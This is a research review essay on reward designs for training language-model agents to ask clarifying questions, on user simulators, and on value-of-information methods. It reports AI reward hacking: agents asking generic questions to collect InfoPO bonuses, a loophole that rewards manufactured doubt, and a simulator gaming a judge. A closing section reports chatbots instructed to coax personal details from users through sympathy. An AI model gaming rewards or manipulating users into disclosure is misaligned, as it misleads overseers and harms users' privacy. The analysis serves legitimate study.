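Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained small language models to play 20 Questions. The agent has 20 yes-or-no questions to find a secret word, and a larger language model that knows the word plays the user. After each answer, the training program checks how probable the agent considers the secret word. If bₜ is that probability after turn t, the change in belief is

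ΔBeliefₜ = log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁

An answer that raises the agent's probability for the solution from 1% to 10% gives a ΔBelief of 2.3 nats, the same as one that raises it from 10% to 100%. CURIO's log-accuracy gain has the same form, but it measures a separate model's belief about the user's type rather than the agent's own belief about the solution.

The reward for each turn is

r = game result + λ × max(ΔBelief, 0) − penalties

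A win adds 2 to the reward for every turn of the game, and a loss adds nothing. Each turn carries a penalty of 0.05, and repeated or badly formatted questions carry larger penalties. For each secret word, the agent plays 16 games, and training reinforces a question if its reward is above the average for that turn.

Before training, Auzina and colleagues checked that the signal was useful. They had models draft eight questions at every turn, look at the answer to each, and keep the question with the largest ΔBelief. Models of all three sizes won more often this way. Choosing questions like this requires knowing the secret word, so a training program can do it but an agent in a real game can't.

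These are the shares of games won with words that had not appeared in training:

| Training | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example games only | 9.97% | 13.34% |
| Reinforcement learning without the bonus | 16.54% | 24.36% |
| ΔBelief-RL | 24.80% | 33.72% |

(Other tables in the paper give 35.65% for the larger model.) DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with about 670 billion parameters and no special training for the game, won 14.35% of games. The method without the bonus also gave each game one score instead of scoring every turn, so the bonus may not account for the whole difference.

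The number of questions per game and the frequency of repeated questions both fell faster during training with the bonus than without it. When Auzina and colleagues allowed 50 questions instead of 20, the larger model's lead over the version without the bonus grew to about 26 percentage points.

The skill also carried over to tasks the agent wasn't trained on. On the personalisation task from STaR-GATE, where the agent questions an invented user before answering, ΔBelief-RL scored up to 15% higher than the method without the bonus. In simulated customer service, it raised the larger model's success rate by 11 percentage points. In one example, a customer's car shakes when idling because of a worn engine mount. The ΔBelief-RL agent asked about the engine, the oil and the spark plugs, and reached the mount with its tenth question. The agent without the bonus kept asking about the make of the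 car and failed.

Like STaR-GATE's score, the ΔBelief bonus gives no reward for learning facts about the user that have no bearing on the answer. But the agent can earn the bonus even when its decision doesn't change. A fitness assistant whose confidence in the right plan rises from 90% to 99% earns about 0.1 nats, even though it would have recommended that plan anyway.

The designer must also know the right answer during training, which is easy when the answer is a secret word but harder when the user wants advice. Auzina and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding belief in a single reference answer may make an agent's output less varied on tasks with several good solutions.

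### Doubt followed by recovery

The max in the formula makes ΔBelief-RL ignore losses, so the agent can earn a reward without any net gain in belief. If the probability it assigns to the right answer falls from 50% to 25% and then returns to 50%, it earns λ × log 2. Without the max, the gains and losses would form a telescoping sum and cancel whenever the agent's belief returned to an earlier level.

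The penalty on turns limits this. Auzina and colleagues found that a λ of 0.1 worked best, which makes the bonus for the recovery 0.07, while the penalty for the two turns is 0.10. A larger drop in belief would still produce a net gain, since the bonus is 0.16 if the probability falls to 10% before recovering. At these settings, the agent gains reward overall whenever its belief falls by a factor of more than about 2.7 and recovers in a single turn.

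The way training assigns credit weakens the incentive further. A question's reward includes its own bonus and the result of the game, but not the bonuses of later questions, so the question that causes the doubt is not rewarded for the recovery. The falling number of questions also suggests that the agents did not learn to draw games out this way, although the researchers did not test this directly.

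ΔBelief-RL ignores negative values of ΔBelief because training worked better without them. ΔBelief ranged from about −22 to 24, so large losses could outweigh the result of the game. This range also helps explain why λ has to be small. At 0.1, the largest gain is worth 2.4, slightly more than winning. At 0.5, it is worth 12, and training collapsed at that weight and above. CURIO could use a weight of 9 because its accuracy-gain bonus measures the change in a probability, which can't exceed 1.

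*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) keeps the losses. Its reward for a question is the full change, up or down, in the log-probability of the user's true goal. By Bayes' rule, this equals

log [P(answer | true goal) / P(answer)]

so a question earns a reward if the answer is more likely from a user with that goal than from users in general. If 90% of users with the goal would give the answer, compared with 30% of all users, the reward is log 3, or 1.1 nats. An answer that points away from the goal earns a negative reward, and a fall followed by a full recovery adds up to zero.

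### Answers that change the next action

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. The agent makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the agent learns nothing, even if some of them asked the right questions. Early in training, this happened in 31% to 76% of groups with the larger of the paper's two models, depending on the benchmark.

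InfoPO fills the gap by measuring how much each reply influenced the agent. Suppose the agent asks a question, receives a reply and takes its next action. The training program computes how probable that action was given the conversation, then replaces the reply with the text "No information found." and computes the probability again. The bonus for the question is

bonus = average over the action's tokens of [log P(token | real reply) − log P(token | masked reply)]

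where tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model writes. If the action were a single token with a probability of 0.8 after the real reply and 0.2 after the masked one, the bonus would be log 4, or 1.39 nats. In an action of ten tokens where only one depends on the reply, the average would be about 0.14.

The calculation needs no further conversation with the user, because it reuses the action that the agent has already taken. It made training take about 1.6 times as long on average. The bonus doesn't require a right answer or a list of user types, so a company could compute it from live conversations, which is impossible with CURIO's accuracy bonuses or ΔBelief. The company would still need a separate source for the task reward.

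### The link to mutual information

Kong and colleagues prove that the expected bonus equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is 1 bit if two replies are equally likely and each leads to a different action, and zero if the agent does the same thing whatever the user says.

The proof defines the agent's behaviour without the reply as an average over all the replies the user might have given, but in practice InfoPO uses the placeholder text instead. Ignoring the averaging over tokens, the expected bonus is then the mutual information plus a term for how differently the agent acts after the placeholder than it does on average after real replies. If a user always answers "OK", the reply carries no information, but the agent might still earn a bonus because the placeholder,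 "No information found.", would have made it ask again. The placeholder's exact wording matters little. Kong and colleagues tried three others, including random tokens, and the average bonus changed by less than 7%.

A second theorem shows that success requires a minimum amount of information. If the user has one of M equally likely goals and the agent must identify it with an error rate of at most δ, the expected bonuses must add up to at least

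log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1)

where h(δ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability δ. With eight goals and an error rate of 10%, the minimum is 3 − 0.47 − 0.28 = 2.25 bits. The theorem doesn't work in reverse, since an agent can collect 2.25 bits about matters that have nothing to do with the goal.

### A gate that lowers the bonus

InfoPO adds the bonus to the task reward through a gate:

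training signal = task score + β × gate × information score

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(s/T))

Both scores are relative to the average for the group of five attempts. The number s is the standard deviation of the attempts' task rewards, β is the bonus weight, and T sets how quickly the gate falls as s rises. If all five attempts fail, s is 0 and the gate is 0.5. If two succeed with a reward of 1 and three fail with 0, s is 0.49, and the gate falls to 0.27 when T is 0.5. Kong and colleagues used that T on two of their three benchmarks. On the third they used 0.05, which practically switches the bonus off as soon as the outcomes differ.

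The gate depends only on how much the outcomes differ, so it opens as wide when all five attempts succeed as when all five fail. When they all succeed, the agent trains on the information score alone, even though it already does the task perfectly and doesn't need more information.

Kong and colleagues tested InfoPO on UserGym, a set of eight tasks that include travel planning and persuasion; ColBench, where the agent writes code to a user's incomplete specification; and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. GPT-4o-mini played the users. The table gives average scores across all the tasks:

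| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Best competing method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| InfoPO without the gate | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| InfoPO without the task reward | 0.312 | 0.319 |

The averages mix success rates with other kinds of score, so they are useful mainly for comparing rows. With the 7-billion-parameter model, InfoPO without the gate did slightly worse than the best competing method, which has no information bonus. So how the designer added the bonus mattered as much as whether there was one. The smaller model, when trained on the bonus alone, did marginally worse than before training. Performance was stable when Kong and colleagues set β between 0.1 and 0.5, but dropped when they raised it to 2.

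### Generic questions

A bonus for influential replies could teach an agent to ask questions like "Could you tell me more?" These tend to get long answers, which affect the agent's next message in many small ways even if they contain nothing useful. Kong and colleagues checked for this form of reward hacking in the 10% of turns with the highest bonuses. They counted a question as targeted if it asked for something on a prepared list of relevant details, such as an order number, and as generic if it was a broad opener.

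| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the highest-bonus turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the highest-bonus turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average bonus for a targeted question | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average bonus for a generic question | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Both columns use the same bonus formula, but without the gate, generic questions earned a larger bonus than targeted ones. This can happen because the bonus depends on how the agent reacts to replies, and training changes those reactions. An agent can raise its reward by asking different questions or by letting its next message depend more on what the user says.

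The gate largely prevented this. But a question counts as targeted if it asks for any detail on the list, even one the agent doesn't need for the task. So the check rules out one crude kind of hacking but doesn't show that each question was worth the user's time.

### Is a changed action a better action?

Nothing in InfoPO's bonus refers to whether the new action is right. Suppose an assistant is undecided between two flights, and the user's reply has one of three effects. With invented probabilities, and treating each action as a single token, the bonuses in nats are:

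| The user's reply | What the assistant does next | ΔBelief, ignoring losses | InfoPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the right flight clear (50% → 90%) | Books the right flight | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Misleads the assistant (50% → 10%) | Books the wrong flight | 0 | 0.59 |
| Mentions the user's home town | Makes a remark about the town | 0 | 2.30 |

In the last row, the remark has a probability of 50% after the real reply and 5% after the masked one. InfoPO gives the same bonus for the right booking as for the wrong one, and a larger one for small talk. Only the task reward can separate these cases, but the gate gives the bonus most weight when the attempts all get the same task reward.

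Kong and colleagues have evidence that the bonus usually goes to sensible behaviour. When they sorted the agent's actions on τ²-Bench after the fact, valid, unrepeated actions had earned an average bonus of 0.38, while invalid, repeated or empty ones had earned 0.02. This shows that the bonus isn't arbitrary, but a valid action can still be a mistake, such as booking the wrong flight.

A later method, CIGAsk, compares real and masked replies as InfoPO does but scores the right answer instead of the next action. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, criticise InfoPO for measuring information with the model it is training, so that the reward drifts as the model changes. CIGAsk uses a frozen copy of the model and rewards a question for

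log P(right answer | real reply) − log P(right answer | masked reply)

A misleading reply now earns a negative reward, though a lower limit keeps it small. CIGAsk also adds 0.3 if the agent asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. Each training example needs a correct answer and a label for whether the request is ambiguous.

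On questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o playing the user, the 7-billion-parameter version asked for clarification in 87% of ambiguous cases and 26% of clear ones. Only about 16% of the questions are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of its requests for clarification would have been unnecessary, despite an explicit penalty for needless questions.

### Swapping one simulated user for another

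The simulated users in these experiments make mistakes. In one game, the customer with the shaking car said it was a Honda, then a Toyota Corolla, then a Honda again. In another game, a simulated user from Ujjain denied that the city was in India.

Both teams tested whether their agents had merely adapted to one simulated user. Auzina and colleagues trained with Qwen3-14B as the user and tested with two much larger models. The agent won 31% of games with one and 38% with the other, compared with 36% with the original. Kong and colleagues replaced their simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-4.1, and average scores rose slightly on UserGym (0.552 to 0.558) and more on τ²-Bench (0.173 to 0.215). These results make it unlikely that the agents depend on the quirks of a single model, although language models may behave alike in ways that people don't.

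### How closely simulated users resemble people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer, normally simulated, in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. They compared these people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, always with the same agent. An index from 0 to 100 measured similarity to human users by combining style, how users share information and react to errors, how often the agent succeeds, and how users rate the agent. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The best simulator scored 76.0, and GPT-4o-mini, which InfoPO used in training, scored 72.1.

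People wrote much less than simulators did. About 29% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. When asked for a name and postcode, one person typed only those, while the simulator replied in full sentences. The person needed eight turns to return an air purifier, and the simulator needed three. Simulators also tended to give details early and to cooperate when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

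These differences make questions look more useful than they would be with real people. When a simulated user willingly gives full answers, almost every question earns a curiosity bonus, and when the user never loses patience, the agent has no reason to stop asking. A policy trained with such users may ask more questions than real people will tolerate, but nobody has yet tested InfoPO or ΔBelief-RL with people.

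The study also casts doubt on the task reward meant to keep InfoPO's bonus in check. τ-bench counts a task as done if the final state of a database matches the expected one. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed this test to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the mismatch comes from known errors in the benchmark. People also recognised when an agent had correctly refused something that company policy forbids, whereas a correct refusal and a completed task get the same pass-or-fail score.

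Simulated users represent some people less accurately than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with American speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Its success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with real users by an average of 12 percentage points for the first group and 20 for the second. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the simulated users matched Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English least well. An agent that practises on simulated users to learn when to ask questions may therefore learn habits that suit some real users much better than others.

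Some of the errors made the agent look worse. On tasks where it had failed in every simulated run, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. But Seshadri and colleagues chose those tasks because the agent had always failed them in simulation, so its success rate with people could not have been lower. Participants in both studies were playing customers with assigned goals, and may have been more patient or less careful than people spending their own money.

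### Training more realistic users

Telling a simulator to act more like a person is not enough to make it do so. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed too much uncertainty, and its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Training on real conversations works better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, rewarded a simulator when a language-model judge could not tell its messages from those of a particular person. They then showed 360 people pairs of messages, one real and one simulated, and the participants mistook the simulated message for the real one 57% of the time for chatbot conversations and 50% for Reddit discussions. This simulator also hacked its reward in early experiments by learning to seem more human to the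 judge than the real person did, so the researchers capped the reward. Passing for a person in a single message is also easier than correctly answering questions about that person's preferences.

A simulator that shows when it is dissatisfied may be more useful for training an agent that asks questions than one that only sounds like a real user. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. Before writing each reply, the simulator gives the chatbot's last message a hidden rating from 1 to 5. The 12-billion-parameter version scored 0.86 on a measure of how closely the statistics of its writing match those of real users, where 1 is a perfect match. A similar model that had only received instructions scored 0.51.

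The researchers then used these ratings as the reward for training chatbots. In principle, such a rating could fall when a chatbot asks a pointless question, which would give the agent a reason to stop asking. Cooperative simulators don't provide one. But the simulator learned from ratings that Gemini had inferred from conversations with real users, who had not rated each message themselves. Gemini labelled 85% of their reactions as neutral. A user who answers a tiresome question without complaint may leave no sign of annoyance for the simulator to learn from.

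## Pricing a question by what the user gains from it

InfoPO's agent receives a bonus whenever a reply changes what it does next, even if the change doesn't help the user. A designer can avoid this by giving no reward for learning and having the agent ask only when the answer's expected benefit to the user is greater than the burden of being asked. The fitness assistant would then ask about the knee as long as that burden is below 0.1, the question's expected benefit, and would never ask where the user grew up.

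Ronald Howard illustrated the idea in 1966 with a company that is bidding for a contract and could pay a clairvoyant for information. Suppose the company's costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 0.28. Knowing its own costs would add only about 0.01. Knowing the lowest rival bid would add 0.28, because the company could bid just below it or stay out. Learning the rival bid provides only one bit more information than learning the costs to the same precision, but it is worth 27 times as much.

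### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ representing what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with only a probability for each possible value. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this gives the machine a reason to learn and the person a reason to teach, although the reward has no separate term for learning or teaching.

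In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Two paperclips are worth 1.04, and one of each item is worth 1. But a robot that sees the person make two paperclips will conclude that the person clearly prefers them and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, a robot that understands this as a hint that the person values them about equally will make 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.04 on their own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

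A question works the same way, since it takes some of the user's time now in return for better help later. Both effects are part of the agent's reward, so it can weigh them without a separate curiosity bonus, which would need its weight tuned and which the agent could collect by prying.

### What the agent has to know about people

To play such a game well, the agent needs a list of possible goals, a probability for each, and a model of how a person with each goal would behave. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that once the designer fixes the model of the person, the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. CURIO's conversations with a user of unknown type are the same kind of problem.

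These problems are hard to solve. In early methods, the number of actions to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor, which also made it possible to drop the assumption that the person acts rationally. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) has since given the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly.

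Faster algorithms don't help if the model of the person is wrong. The original definition assumes that people know what they want and that their wants don't change. Someone who has never taken a long flight may guess that they prefer a window seat, and the agent would treat the guess as knowledge. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that helps a person who is still finding out which options they like. One of the researchers later wrote in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* that it isn't at all obvious how to build this into practical algorithms, and that the paper had sidestepped the problem.

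### A building assistant in Minecraft

Most assistance games in early experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, but only the player can see the blueprint. Each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, their shared reward rises by 1, and each incorrect placement or removal lowers it by 1.

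A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best of several modified versions built only 7% of the house. Because the reward was shared, the assistant had good reason to work out what the player wanted, but the reward was too noisy for it to learn to do so.

The AssistanceZero algorithm trains one part of its network to predict the finished house and another to predict the player's next action. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate the results of its possible moves before choosing one. It built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated player's actions from 200 to 158.

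The simulated player also had to behave like a person. A player trained only to maximize reward finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Laidlaw and colleagues combined planning with imitation of five people they had recorded building houses, and the resulting player finished 26%.

They then tested the assistant with real players. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, it averaged 3.1, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Players also needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. The assistant could not ask questions, but it learned from what players did. When it had built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

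Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots in a similar way. Messages would be the moves, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the chatbot had completed the task. The chatbot would then have a reason to ask about anything the user had left out. Nobody has yet shown that this works. As with InfoPO, if the simulated user were endlessly patient, the chatbot would not learn that questions burden real users.

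### A seat preference that pays off over several flights

An assistant that serves the same person for months can reuse an answer. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller's seat preference. Asking about it reduces the user's benefit by 0.15, and knowing it adds 0.05 for each flight booking. An assistant that considers only the current booking expects a net loss of 0.10 from asking, so it doesn't ask. The calculation is the same for every later flight, so it never learns the preference. Over four flights, however, the answer would add 0.20, for a net gain of 0.05. The question is worth asking if the assistant expects to use the answer more than 0.15/0.05 = 3 times.

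Their method, Active Preference Acquisition (APA), calculates

value of asking = expected gain over future tasks − 0.5 × effort − 0.25 × disclosure risk

The user pays the effort cost even when refusing to answer, and the disclosure risk counts only if they do answer.

Before the first task and again at each task, a small language model chooses up to ten unknown facts about the user from a fixed catalogue and forecasts how often each kind of task will come up. A program estimates the value of each fact by solving sample tasks with and without it, averaging over the possible answers. It asks the question with the highest net value per unit of effort, then recalculates, because one answer can make another less useful. It stops when no remaining question is worth the effort or when it reaches an effort limit.

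Wang and colleagues tested APA on 180 synthetic users, each with 27 attributes, about half of them hidden at the start. Some attributes, such as a favourite colour, had no effect on any task. A program played the user, answering truthfully but refusing highly sensitive questions. Each user had ten tasks, such as booking a hotel or arranging a meeting, and each task scored between 0 and 1. Net utility is the total score minus the costs of effort and disclosure:

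| Which questions the assistant asks | Questions per user | Task score | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.289 | 6.289 |
| All of them | 13.5 | 7.263 | 4.918 |
| Those a language model thinks most worth knowing | 11.3 | 7.080 | 5.631 |
| Those worth their cost for the current task | 2.0 | 6.853 | 6.664 |
| APA's choice | 3.7 | 7.109 | 6.755 |
| The best choice in hindsight | 2.1 | 7.265 | 7.058 |

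Asking every question gave the highest task score of any practical method, but once the burden of the questions was counted, users were worse off than if they had been asked nothing. An assistant that knew the hidden answers and the future tasks could have skipped almost all of the questions and matched the score with about two.

Most of APA's advantage comes from weighing a question's benefit against the burden of asking it at all, since the rule that looks only at the current task does nearly as well. After accounting for the other comparisons, the gap of 0.091 between them could be due to chance. Looking ahead matters more over longer periods. With 20 tasks, about a third of the preferences that were worth learning and within budget were like the seat preference, worthwhile only because the assistant could reuse them. The current-task rule learned 5% of these and APA learned 80%. Among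 users who had at least one, APA's advantage in net utility was 0.263, which is unlikely to be chance. But the best choice in hindsight included only 45% of these preferences, so APA still asked too many questions.

Removing the effort penalty from the formula made APA ask 1.79 times as many questions and lowered net utility by 0.257. Removing the risk penalty instead raised disclosure risk from 0.058 to 0.092 but barely changed the task score, so users gained almost nothing from the additional disclosures. In both versions, the simulated user still refused the most sensitive questions, which real people may be more willing to answer.

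### Leaving the choice to a language model

The language model's choices included every irrelevant attribute that the assistant didn't already know. One reason is that the model wasn't told to stop. But when Wang and colleagues limited it to the effort APA had used on the same user, its net utility was still only 6.188, which is lower than asking nothing and no better than the 6.234 for questions picked at random. Its questions also carried more than three times the disclosure risk of the random ones. The model had only 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might choose better.

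Language models also differ in which information they rate as worth pursuing. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, had 11 open-weight models judge whether arguments from a debating collection were worth pursuing for each of 71 topics. For most pairs of models, the correlation between their judgments was 0.2 to 0.6. One argument was that a multi-party system makes it harder to win a majority. For the topic of opposing collectivism, three models gave a probability near one that this argument was worth pursuing, while all three Qwen models gave a probability near zero. A designer who leaves such decisions to a language model therefore influences them by choosing the model.

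De Lima and Yang also point out that the value of information depends on having a definite decision to make, such as whom to hire. A journalist or an oral historian may have no such decision. Even a recruiter, who does have one, may never discover that a candidate once worked at NASA if they ask only about a fixed list of topics. APA's catalogue is such a list, so APA can't find out anything its designer hadn't thought of.

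### Who should set the prices?

The net utilities depend on the prices of effort and risk, 0.5 and 0.25, which Wang and colleagues chose themselves. If the assistants had asked the same questions but both prices had been different, the results would have been:

| Prices | No questions | All questions | Current-task rule | APA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as high | 6.29 | 7.03 | 6.83 | 7.07 |
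| As chosen | 6.29 | 4.92 | 6.66 | 6.76 |
| Twice as high | 6.29 | 2.57 | 6.47 | 6.40 |

At a tenth of the chosen prices, asking everything is nearly as good as APA. At double the prices, APA falls behind the current-task rule. (In practice both methods would ask fewer questions if the prices rose, so the last row shows only how sensitive the comparison is.)

No experiment can determine prices that are right for everyone, because people differ. One traveller may enjoy talking about their preferences, while another only wants the ticket. Telling an assistant about a food allergy may carry no risk for most people, but someone hiding an illness from an employer may consider it risky.

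The company that runs the assistant is poorly placed to set the price of disclosure because it may profit from what it learns, while the user bears most of the harm if the information leaks or someone misuses it. Users know best how much a question bothers them, but they often can't tell where their answers will end up. A reasonable division would let users set the price of effort and have someone independent of the company set a minimum price for disclosure, which users could raise. Wang and colleagues don't propose this division, but they recommend that an assistant ask only with consent and that users be able to see, edit and delete what it has learned. They also warn that their risk term doesn't guarantee privacy.

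### Asking first or being corrected later

Sometimes the easiest way to learn what someone meant is to answer and see whether they object. If a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, an assistant can ask which film they mean, or it can name the actor from the 1947 original and let the user correct it if they meant the remake. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning (REVOIR), a method that compares these options. It treats the conversation as an assistance game and needs no training.

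REVOIR uses a language model to list several things the user might have meant and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. For each candidate question, it simulates how a user with each meaning would reply, drafts the answer it would then give, and scores how well that answer would serve the user. It subtracts penalties for asking and compares the result with the value of answering now. If the user can correct a wrong answer, it also includes the expected information from the correction.

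The costs come from word budgets that users set for themselves. A user might be willing to read 100 words and write 50. A message within the budget has a cost of 0. Beyond that, the cost rises steadily to 1 at twice the budget, so a 75-word reply from this user would have a cost of 0.5. The formula penalizes long messages but doesn't count questions, so several short questions may have no cost.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that was identical except that it maximized information gain. On ambiguous factual questions, using a small language model and the largest word budgets, they found:

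| Method | Questions asked | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
| Maximize information gain | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Answer after seeing the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

The middle two rows differ little in score, but REVOIR asked about 40% fewer questions than the information-gain version. The information-gain version kept asking because it was rewarded for becoming more certain, even when its answer would stay the same. Another method, which drafted 20 responses at every turn and took a vote, scored slightly higher than REVOIR with about as many questions, but used more than three times as much computation.

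When users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR relied on those corrections and asked fewer questions. At a somewhat smaller budget, it went from 5.2 questions per conversation to 2.4 questions and 1.2 corrections. The information-gain version went from 8.2 questions to 7.8 questions and 1.5 corrections, so its users had to do more in total than before.

The second test was a simulated kitchen, where an assistant cooked for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

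Both tests used simulated users. REVOIR mostly kept its lead when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made these users inattentive, with a one-in-five chance of replies such as "Just go with your best guess." They also had nine people from their university read finished conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. These judges agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. They would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, although six of those 10 conflicted with the user's intended meaning. If real users are this lenient, they may need less clarification than simulated ones.

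Some assistants cover every possibility instead of asking what the user meant. For the Santa question, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed actors from five versions of the story. Such answers scored higher than those from any method that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalize length. The user has to read more instead of replying to a question, which suits someone browsing a list of search results better than someone who wants a single name.

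### Letting users set an asking budget

Many people could say how many questions they would put up with, though few could rate the burden of a question on a scale from 0 to 1. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Vision* that home assistants let people set an asking budget, postpone questions and mark situations in which the assistant shouldn't interrupt. The paper has no experiment, so it is unknown whether people would use these settings or choose budgets that suit them.

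A budget limits the number of questions but doesn't ensure they are good. The language model with the same effort limit as APA still left users worse off than if it had asked nothing. A strict limit can also block a valuable question. APA's limit of 0.5 units of effort per task ruled out six attributes that took more effort to ask about, even if the assistant could have used the answers many times. Wang and colleagues suggest letting unused effort carry over, so that an assistant that has asked nothing for a few bookings can ask one demanding question.

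An and colleagues add that an assistant should sometimes stop asking even when it could ask more questions. A person who sometimes wants the blinds closed and sometimes doesn't may have no fixed preference, or may decide for reasons the assistant can't observe. More questions won't make such a person predictable. The assistant could instead alternate between acceptable options or choose whichever is easiest to undo, and ask only when a mistake would be serious.

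## What people give away when a chatbot draws them out

Some chatbots in the following experiments were instructed to ask personal questions, and others were trained on users' ratings. None received a curiosity bonus, but the experiments show what can happen to people when a chatbot succeeds in learning about them, and a bonus would strengthen that behaviour.

### An experiment on disclosure

For *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) built 12 chatbots by combining three open-weight language models with four sets of instructions. They randomly assigned each of 502 people to one chatbot and let them talk about anything they liked. Participants knew only that the study concerned their experience with the chatbot. The researchers explained the full purpose afterwards and let anyone withdraw their data.

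The instructions produced four styles:

- The ordinary chatbots had no instructions to collect information.
- The direct chatbots openly asked for personal details.
- The help-first chatbots responded to the user's request and then asked for personal details.
- The reciprocal chatbots did the same, but also offered sympathy, reassurance and stories about other people.

| Chatbot | Personal details collected | Conversations in which people showed discomfort | Confirmed cases of people giving false details |
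|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost none | – | 3 |
| Direct | The most | 33.6% | 16 |
| Help-first | About as many as direct | 19% | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than direct, but clearly more than ordinary | None | 4 |

More than 90% of the people who talked to a direct, help-first or reciprocal chatbot revealed something personal. When the researchers instead offered people a more personalized chat in return for entering their details in a form, only 24% entered any. People most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their income or health conditions.

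People thought the direct and help-first chatbots asked for too much, found their questions less relevant, and rated the risk to their privacy as higher. Some protected themselves with vague or invented answers, such as "My name is Josh (fictitious for safety reasons)". Another participant felt "interrogated". The totals in the table include false details, so they overstate how much these chatbots learned.

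The reciprocal chatbots asked for personal information about as often, but people reacted very differently. Participants trusted these chatbots as much as the ordinary ones, found the questions just as relevant and justified, and were no more likely to report giving false information. A few disliked the anecdotes because they seemed fake coming from a machine, but nobody complained about the supportive tone.

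CURIO's accuracy bonuses reward only true beliefs about the user. A chatbot trained on such a bonus with real people could learn the reciprocal style, which gets fewer false answers. A task reward based on users' ratings might discourage interrogation, but it probably wouldn't discourage a sympathetic style that leads people to trust the chatbot.

The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, collected more personal information than the two smaller ones. People noticed that it asked for too much, but they didn't rate it as riskier or less trustworthy. Each person had only one conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether people become more guarded over time. Participants may have trusted the chatbots more because a university ran the study.

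### When telling a chatbot more helps

A chatbot sometimes needs to ask personal questions to help a user. One participant was thinking of changing jobs and expected the chatbot to ask about their skills. It asked for their name and age instead, and they had to repeat their original question. A question about skills would also have been personal, but its answer would have had a higher value of information.

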